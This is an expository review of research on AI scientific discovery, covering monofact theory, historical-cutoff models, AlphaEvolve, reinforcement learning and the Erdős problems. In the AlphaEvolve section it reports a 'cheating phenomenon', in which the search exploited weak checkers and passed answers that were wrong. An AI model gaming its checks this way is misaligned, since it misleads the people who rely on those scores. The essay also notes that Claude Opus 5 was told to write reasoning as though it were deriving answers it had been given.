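The formulas are better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to estimate α and β for a real field. In their study of hallucination, Miao and Kearns also found that the exact weights on monofacts and miscalibration varied a great deal between models and datasets.

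### Materials and DNA edits after the cutoff

The theory predicts that a model trained on more monofacts will make more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues designed experiments to test this and had Claude and GPT models implement them. The experiments further trained two publicly downloadable models on scientific data: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, with a cutoff of August 2024.

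In the materials task, the model receives a set of chemical elements and some target properties, such as stability and whether the material is metallic. It also receives the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element is at each position. It must predict the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in its September 2025 copy.

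A monofact here is a set of elements that occurs in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide both contain only hydrogen and oxygen, so that set is not a monofact if both compounds appear in the training data. The team built training sets of equal size, with the share of monofacts ranging from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They first trained the models to answer directly on 10,000 examples, then trained them on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. The team gave Opus 5 the correct answer and told it to write as if it were working the answer out.

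The genomics task gives the model a 200-base stretch of DNA and a desired change in how strongly that DNA drives gene activity in three types of human cell. The model has to name the single edit that produces the change. The data came out in October 2024, after both cutoffs, so the team held back a random part of them for the test.

Discoveries increased steadily with the monofact rate in both fields, for both models, after either stage of training, and with one attempt or 16. On materials, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test formulas within 16 attempts when trained with no monofacts, 22.5% when half of its training examples were monofacts, and 27.8% when all were.

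The model also had a lot of help, because it was given the atomic positions of the material it was supposed to find. Without them, the best score fell to 20.6%, although the gain from monofacts stayed about the same (6.7 points instead of 6.5). Given only the list of elements, the model still found 13.9%. The scoring was also strict, because a different formula that met every requirement counted as a failure.

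The materials test was out of distribution in composition. For 72.3% of the later materials, no training material contained the same set of elements. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the mix of elements across the whole test set was also about 13 times as far from the training data as that of a held-out sample from the 2024 copy. The genomics test drew its examples at random from the same dataset as the training examples, so it was not out of distribution in any such way, and its result provides less evidence about the failure premise.

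Uzunoglu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Asking the model to reason longer raised its scores but did not remove the effect of monofacts. Training data with more monofacts usually also contains more distinct sets of elements, so they built new training data with 10,000 examples drawn from the same 5,000 element sets each time. Discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. When they repeated the second stage's training data three or five times, calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the benefit of monofacts disappeared, as the theory predicts.

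Monofacts from one field helped a model in a second field only when it had also trained on the second field. Models trained on both materials and DNA tended to find more materials as the share of DNA monofacts rose. Models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, whatever their monofact rate.

The theory only partly explains the results on later materials. It predicts that monofacts help because they lead a model to produce more unseen statements, both true and false. That happened on held-out materials from the 2024 copy, where discoveries and hallucinations rose together. But on the 2025 materials, 98 to 99% of the model's answers were already unseen formulas at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly grow. Instead, more of the guesses were right as the monofact rate rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shift between the two copies, and note that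 their ceiling need not hold under such a shift. The later materials support a looser claim, that seeing many things once teaches a model patterns that carry over to unfamiliar chemistry.

That claim still counts against a strong version of the premise that models fail at out-of-distribution work. A fairly small model found about a quarter of the later materials within 16 attempts, and most of those used element combinations that were absent from this training. The answers were new, but they were of a familiar type, and people had already written the questions.

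### What the bounds leave out

Both bounds apply to a model that produces one statement at a time with nobody checking it, so they don't limit what a search with a reliable checker can find. Even at the example's floor of 0.0072 per attempt, 500 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one discovery. For the 16-attempt scores, the testers already acted as the checker by looking for the recorded answer among the 16.

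Mathematics fits the theory badly for a different reason. Kalai and Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts, such as a book's publication date, from systematic facts that follow from rules, such as 2.345754 being smaller than 8.754. Their bound concerns arbitrary facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that scientific discoveries fall between the two, because scientists often reach them through a plausible guess. That is reasonable for a new material, but a theorem follows from axioms already in the training data. The theory treats any statement that the data already settle as observed, so if "settle" includes everything one could deduce, a proof of a famous conjecture would not count as a discovery. Mathematics is difficult because the deduction is hard to find, and the theory has no term for that difficulty.

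It has no place for new concepts either, because the list of possible statements is fixed from the start and a model can only distribute probability among them. The ceiling on discovery therefore limits the number of new answers per guess. Hassabis chose a different sort of achievement for his test, the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

### The Einstein test

DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive independently at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He said he would regard a system that could do this as artificial general intelligence. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI systems in the same way on known scientific breakthroughs more generally.

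Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack what such a discovery requires. He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. Experience prompts an intuitive jump to axioms, and people then deduce consequences they can test. In his view, language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but they cannot make the jump.

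According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that a model can make the easy jump of choosing the best explanation from a known list, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that it can invent a cause that no one has yet described.

General relativity is Zahavy's main example because there was so little evidence that a new theory was needed. AI systems usually learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and Newton's theory of gravity made very few errors. The known exception was a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, existed. Zahavy expects that a system driven by prediction error would also have added a planet. Einstein instead started by imagining that a person in free fall would not feel gravity, and Zahavy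 thinks language models lack this kind of bodily imagination.

This argument has a gap, because Newton's theory had a problem besides its disagreement with observations. In that theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system that had read about both theories could have noticed this conflict without any new measurement. Zahavy may well be right, though, that noticing it would not have led a language model to Einstein's solution.

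According to The Decoder, Zahavy also concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The choice of training cutoff therefore matters, because Einstein published some of those assumptions years before he had the theory. In 1907 he set out the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, the idea that came from imagining free fall. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun would bend starlight.

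Training data that runs to the end of 1911 would already describe the jump that Zahavy considers impossible for a model. A model trained on that data would still have to connect gravity with curved spacetime and find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. Testing the jump itself would require stopping the training data in about 1906.

### Models that know only old text

A proper Einstein test needs a model trained on nothing written after its cutoff date. Several groups have built such models, though not always to test for discovery. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440. It was built to imitate the prose of the period, which it did much better than a modern model, though its text was less coherent.

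*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a much larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. As of April 2026, its makers knew of no larger model of this kind. They raise Hassabis's question and suggest testing the model on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They do not report trying any of these, but they did run two simpler tests.

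One test measured how well a model could predict the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The descriptions became harder to predict for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. This is weak evidence about foresight, because new names and words would be hard to predict even if the model could have foreseen the events.

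The other test bears more directly on the failure premise. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some sample Python programs and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts per problem. Digital computers did not exist when the training texts appeared, so programming them was out of distribution. The pre-1931 models did far worse than similar models trained on web pages, and solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples.

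In one success, the model wrote a program to decode a cipher. It had seen the function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to shift the letters back. This small but correct change suggests that the model had some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. The success rate also rose slowly with model size.

The developer Michael Hla built models aimed at physics. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905. Its documentation describes it as familiar with Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not with special relativity or the photon. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes Hla's plan to train the related GPT-1900 further, first on old physics texts, then on conversations, and finally by reinforcement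 learning aimed at discovery.

A success by one of these models would be impressive only if its developers had kept later knowledge out of its training data, which has proved difficult. Libraries misdate some documents, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts into the text. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a program that flags anachronistic phrases. Even so, an earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

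The standard version of Hla's GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900, so he also built a stricter one. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, one branch also trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900, and Lorentz published his transformations, the core of the mathematics of special relativity, in 1904. A model trained on those texts might produce either result from memory.

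Later ideas can also get in when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's replies and another to generate practice conversations, and they accept that this gave talkie some modern habits. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model called TypewriterLM, whose makers avoided the problem by taking all of the assistant's lines in its training conversations from historical sources. They also tested what models knew about events after their cutoffs, to measure leakage, and about events before them, to measure how much history the models had learned. Even the largest historical models recalled only a modest share of the events before their cutoffs.

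That last result shows why a failed Einstein test would currently be weak evidence about the limits of language models in general. A model that has trouble recalling the history in its training data is unlikely to revise the foundations of physics. More data would help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. They expect this to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far behind the systems of 2026. Most of their corpus is also in English, although Einstein published his early papers on gravity in German.

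Researchers who want a more capable model have to use one trained on modern text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles, without the field's technical terms, and tests whether such models can solve them. Removing the terms makes simple recall harder, but the model was probably trained on text about the discovery and may recognize the problem in its new wording.

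A recent cutoff, like the one in the materials experiment, is a compromise between the two. It reduces leakage more than rewording does, but doesn't rule it out. A formula that was new to the database in 2025 may have appeared elsewhere earlier, and Claude Opus 5, the 2026 model that wrote the reasoning for the second stage of training, could have passed on later chemistry. Two findings make leakage an unlikely explanation for the main result. Both models predicted the text of the later crystal structures less well than that of the training ones, and the effect of monofacts was already present before Opus 5's reasoning entered the training.

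An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak to the model. But testers also have no recorded discovery to compare with the model's answer, so they need another way to check it.

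## Program search with an automatic checker: AlphaEvolve

For some unsolved problems, a short program can check a proposed solution. For example, nobody may know how to multiply two matrices in fewer steps, but a computer can confirm that a proposed procedure works and count its steps. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines language models with such a checker. Some of its results cannot have come from its training data, because nobody had found them before.

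### How the loop works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which people define the problem and the system looks for a solution. The user writes an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and may add equations or papers as background. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

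1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with an edit, giving the lines to find and the lines to replace them with.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

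The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs because a search that builds only on the best program so far can stop improving.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models did not help. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with better models, though most samples still fail.

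### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The textbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Saving one more is worthwhile because larger matrices can be split into blocks too. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices, which need five levels of 4×4 blocks, takes about 282 million multiplications at 49 per level and about 255 million at 48.

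Before AlphaEvolve, a more specialized AI system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, Strassen's 49 had stood for 56 years. (Some known procedures used fewer multiplications, but they do not work on blocks.)

A scheme with r multiplications has the form

AB = Σ L_s(A) · R_s(B) · P_s, for s = 1 to r,

where L_s(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, R_s(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and P_s is a matrix of weights that says where each product goes in the answer. The formula must hold for all A and B, which amounts to 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations between the weights. A computer can check these almost instantly, but finding weights that satisfy them is hard.

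AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that fills in random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each edited program on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. It scored the program on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. To rule out solutions that were only approximately correct, the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number.

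The improved program resulted from 15 edits. It added random noise to the weights, occasionally replaced some of them, and penalized weights that were far from an integer or half-integer. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve also reduced the best known number of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes, but only matched the record for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

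The language model wrote optimization code, which is common in its training data, and that code calculated the weights, so the model never had to write down the 48-multiplication scheme itself. No one had seen the scheme before, which makes it out of distribution in the strongest sense, but the edits that led to it were much more ordinary. Novikov and colleagues credit the edits with several original ideas. However, the edits added noise and penalties, which are familiar in machine learning, so the method was new mainly as a combination.

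People soon improved the result. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Their version needed 315 other operations, such as additions, which can cancel the saving from fewer multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced these to 204. Going by the leading terms of the formulas for total operations, the 315-operation version needs fewer operations than a standard form of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about 10^17 rows, while the 204-operation version does so from about a million rows.

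It is still an open question whether 47 multiplications are enough for complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as a challenge for AI systems, but warns that more computing power alone might solve it without any mathematical insight. One common kind of local search would not find a 47-multiplication method by starting from the 48-multiplication version without complex numbers. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that the standard small change in such a search, called a flip, cannot be applied to any pair of that version's 48 terms.

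For very large matrices, the best theoretical results come from proofs. Applied repeatedly, the 48-multiplication scheme takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.7925 for n×n matrices, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's. Decades earlier, theorists had already brought the exponent below 2.4. An OpenAI preprint dated October 2, 2026 gives an upper bound of 2.25 on the exponent, and *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication* (2026) extends that bound to further number systems. AlphaEvolve is designed to find particular objects, but a bound of this kind needs an argument that covers matrices of every size.

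### What repeated attempts can achieve

The 15 edits help explain how a search can reach a program that a model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit has a 1% chance of being right on any attempt. The chance of getting all 15 right at once is 0.01^15, or 10^−30. But if the score rises after each correct edit, the system can keep that edit and work on the next. Each edit then takes about 100 attempts, and all 15 take about 1,500. This only works if the score increases with partial progress. If it rose only after the fifteenth edit, the system would have no basis for keeping the earlier correct ones.

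The quality of the checker also matters. Take again a problem that a model solves in 0.1% of independent attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the model has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once, and it produces about 10 right answers on average. A perfect checker accepts only those. A checker that also passes 1% of wrong answers accepts about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

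| Share of wrong answers that pass | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 999 | 1% |

Most accepted answers will be right only if the checker's error rate is lower than the share of the model's answers that are right. Models are right less often on harder problems, so those problems need better checkers. A checker good enough for homework, where a model is usually right, may be useless for research.

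In its strict form, the ceiling argument is that the chance of success per attempt is zero, so no number of attempts helps. This is difficult to establish. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so its chance of writing a given proof is rarely exactly zero, though it may be far too small to matter. For example, a program that picked each of 1,000 words at random from a list of 100,000 would have one chance in 10^5,000 of producing a particular text. Failed attempts cannot prove that the chance is zero either. After 1,000 failures in a row, a true success rate of 0.3% is still just about plausible.

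### Sixty-seven problems

A single record is weak evidence of how often the method works. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, set out to report failures as well as successes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems (34%) and matched it for 36 (54%). It fell short on the other 8 (12%).

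These percentages don't describe mathematics in general, because the team mostly chose problems that could be restated as maximizing or minimizing a number. Some had already been solved, so the best possible outcome was to match the known answer. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team took a day or two for each, often working outside their fields.

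For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object, as it had with the matrices. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. A program produced by one request to a language model could therefore test millions of candidates. On one problem about functions, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars.

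In another mode, the team asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every size of a problem, but showed it its own solutions only for small sizes. One such problem was to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, a set that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction slightly better than the best known one. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

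The four-dimensional construction also shows how hard it is to judge novelty. Outside one part of the space, it matched a construction from a published paper, apart from trivial changes of variable. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model may have learned from it during training, so the construction could be a rediscovery or partly recalled from training data.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements change the score smoothly. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch would give a near miss the same score as a wild guess. A score based on the distances between the cylinders distinguishes the two, and using it led to faster and better results.

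They think AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. This supports a modest version of the ceiling argument, limited to one method in 2025. But it also undermines the novelty premise, because it means that some open problems needed only patient work with known ideas.

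The search also exploited weak checkers. The team called this a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a checker tested whether a function was positive at only a limited number of points, AlphaEvolve would find a function that was negative between them. A search that keeps whatever scores well favors answers that exploit the checker's mistakes, so the table above, which assumes that wrong answers pass by chance, is too optimistic.

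People contributed expertise and hints as well as the evaluator. AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the field wrote the prompt. In one experiment on Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, it at first missed the best known size by a wide margin. It found several sets of that size after the team told it only that one was possible, an assurance that researchers don't have when they work on an open problem.

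Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions. Designing the evaluator had become part of their research.

AlphaEvolve has also led mathematicians to a structure they were not looking for. Quanta Magazine reports that Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues wanted examples that maximize the d-invariant, which measures the complexity of certain sets of permutations. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code overnight. Ellenberg noticed that the code became much shorter when the number of items being permuted was a power of two. The mathematicians studied those cases and found that the sets formed high-dimensional cubes, a structure that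 Williamson said had been in plain sight for 50 years. AlphaEvolve found the examples, but people recognized what they had in common, which the evaluator did not score.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The discussion so far has assumed that the language model's hit rate is fixed, but developers can raise it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker marks its answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. People disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new or only makes it quicker to find solutions it could already have produced.

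*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

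Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none, so its average rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model can solve only A.

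Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set of school mathematics. The model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one line of reasoning was valid.

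They also found that the base model gave the trained models' solutions about as high a probability as the solutions it was most likely to write itself. This test covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of success rates. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the small model's success rate at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion is a version of the ceiling argument, which holds that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base version could already do. They limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. They suggest that the models may explore too little, or may need to interact with an environment over many turns. In games such as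 Go, however, reinforcement learning has produced new strategies.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training can take a model beyond its base version if the problems come in a suitable order. Ordinary training might miss hard problems because the model rarely solves them. In one set-up, the model tried each problem eight times per round. If it has a 0.1% chance of success on a problem, all eight attempts will fail more than 99% of the time, and training has nothing to reinforce. Practice on easier problems could raise the chance of success on the harder ones until the model starts to get some right.

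Other evidence is suggestive but indirect. Models trained to reason at length have succeeded on the first ARC test since late 2024, while ordinary language models, even very large ones, have done poorly. But the test allows very few attempts, so a base model might still succeed with thousands. Outsiders usually cannot test this on the leading commercial models because the companies do not release the base versions.

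For research, the dispute may matter less than it seems, because training that only makes existing abilities more likely to succeed can still have very large effects. If a proof has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the proof once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 80%, the model will complete the proof about once in nine attempts. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not complete the whole proof. Yue and colleagues' tests could not detect a gain like this on problems that the base model can already solve within a few hundred attempts.

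### Training on the problem itself

AlphaEvolve's language models do not change during a search. They learn about the problem only from the earlier programs in their prompts. Some newer systems continue training the model on the problem during the search.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents one such method, TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single unsolved problem. The model makes attempts, an evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model before it tries again. The goal is one excellent solution, even if the model gets worse at everything else, whereas training usually aims for a model that does well on many future problems.

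The method set new records on almost all the problems its developers tried, using a model that anyone can download. It also beat ThetaEvolve, an earlier system, with the same model and the same amount of computing. As *CURIO* (2026) points out, ThetaEvolve also trains its model during the search, so that comparison can't show how much the training contributed. *CURIO* describes training during the search and searching with a fixed model as complementary.

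TTT-Discover describes its test problem as "hard because it was out-of-distribution" and says that the model's attempts then supply a distribution specific to the problem. Whether a problem is out of distribution therefore depends on when it is judged. It may be unlike anything in the model's training at first, but after thousands of scored attempts, the training includes many near misses at that same problem.

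This makes the ceiling argument harder to defend. Research can be out of distribution if "training" means only what the model learned before it started on the problem, but a model that keeps learning won't necessarily keep failing at it. If "training" also includes what the model learns while working on the problem, the model may still fail, but the problem does not stay out of distribution. Similarly, a mathematician who has spent five years on a conjecture is no longer new to it.

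Training on the problem has the same weakness as AlphaEvolve's search, because it depends on the score. It also needs many checks, and at one laboratory experiment a day, 10,000 would take 27 years. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a statistical model to predict which candidates are worth testing, to reduce the number of checks. The paper also distinguishes exploration, which tests uncertain candidates that a search can already reach, from discovery, which makes new kinds of candidate reachable.

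Many conjectures lack a useful score for a different reason. Lean can confirm a finished proof with very little compute, but it cannot measure how close an unfinished one is to working. A system that attempts such a conjecture has to estimate on its own which partial ideas are worth pursuing.

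## Open conjectures: the Erdős problems and the unit distance disproof

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects these problems, the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom objected at once. On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers with solutions he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

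The search was still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 located published solutions to 10 problems and partial progress on 10 others. But a published solution may also be in the training data, so finding one is not evidence against the failure premise.

### What an open-problem list contains

At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. A problem can be listed as open because it is hard, because few people have tried it, or because nobody has noticed the answer.

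In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases. They had Google's Gemini work through 700 conjectures marked as open, used AI to filter its answers, and gave the answers that remained to human experts. Of the 13 problems this addressed, eight already had solutions in the literature and five received solutions that seemed new. They concluded that these problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

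Some open problems are also very recent. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI. Of the 329 problems with a known date, 92 were from before 2000, but 36 were from 2026.

Loose wording can also make it unclear whether a problem has been solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had translated into Lean. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems. In one of the others, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

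Even an unpublished solution may be a minor variation on a published one. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Lean cannot detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that a technique's absence from a dated collection of formal proofs does not prove that the technique is new either.

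People check whether an AI's solution is new by searching the literature for earlier ones. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls that problem the first on Bloom's site that AI recognizably solved on its own with no earlier solution known. KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, looked for one and found none. The paper concedes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

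A famous problem offers better protection, because so many experts have looked for a solution that they would probably know of one.

### Erdős's question about distances

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with one-unit spacing gives nearly 2n. Erdős did better with a finer grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance exactly 1, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Counting 12 for every point counts each pair twice, so a large grid of this kind has nearly 6n pairs. A spacing based on a number that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways gives even more pairs.

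With a well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs is at least n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. This grows only slightly faster than n, because the extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3).

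Most experts believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Noga Alon writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem. Bloom suspects most of them spent their time trying to prove the conjecture. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The model showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

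The construction generalizes Erdős's grid. One can write a grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, and two points are one unit apart when their difference is a complex number of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. These numbers belong to a number field, a number system that extends the fractions with the roots of a polynomial, here x² + 1. The polynomial's degree gives the degree of the field, in this case 2. The model used a sequence of fields whose degrees grow without limit. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the argument runs as follows:

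1. Take a field of degree 2f. Its version of the whole numbers, suitably scaled, forms a regular lattice in a space with f complex coordinates.
2. Keep the lattice points inside a bounded window, and record just one of the f coordinates of each. A complex number is a point in the plane, so this gives a set of points in the plane.
3. Look for lattice steps of size 1 in that coordinate, since each of them produces unit distances. The fields are of a special type, called CM fields, in which a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. These steps are therefore short, and many start and end inside the window.
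4. Count. Suppose there are at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, counted from both ends, where A and B are fixed and B is larger. Then n points have at least n^(log B/log A) unit distances on this count. The exponent is above 1 and does not fall as f grows.

The hard part is keeping B above A as the degree rises. This requires fields whose lattices do not become too sparse and which contain very many numbers of size 1. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable fields from Golod and Shafarevich's work on infinite "towers", in which each field contains the one before. The method for finding numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

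The disproof therefore connected discrete geometry with algebraic number theory. Researchers in coding theory and sphere packing had used such towers before, but their problems already involved many dimensions. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit for a problem about the plane.

The exponent in the simplified proof is 1 + ε, where ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so n would need roughly 5 × 10^36 digits for n^ε to reach 2. Alon and colleagues did not try to make the exponent large, and *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) uses the same strategy to derive another explicit value. But the example shows why somebody had to check the disproof's reasoning and could not just plot the points and count, as a program can to check one of AlphaEvolve's objects.

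Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt, who knew this part of number theory, and he soon became convinced the proof was correct. Nine mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Litt, then published a proof a few pages long. One of them, Will Sawin, had noticed that the construction needed only one prime number, where the model had used many. Bloom describes the original proof as completely valid but says people improved it significantly. According to the nine, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then worked on the presentation with Codex, an OpenAI tool.

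### How original the disproof was

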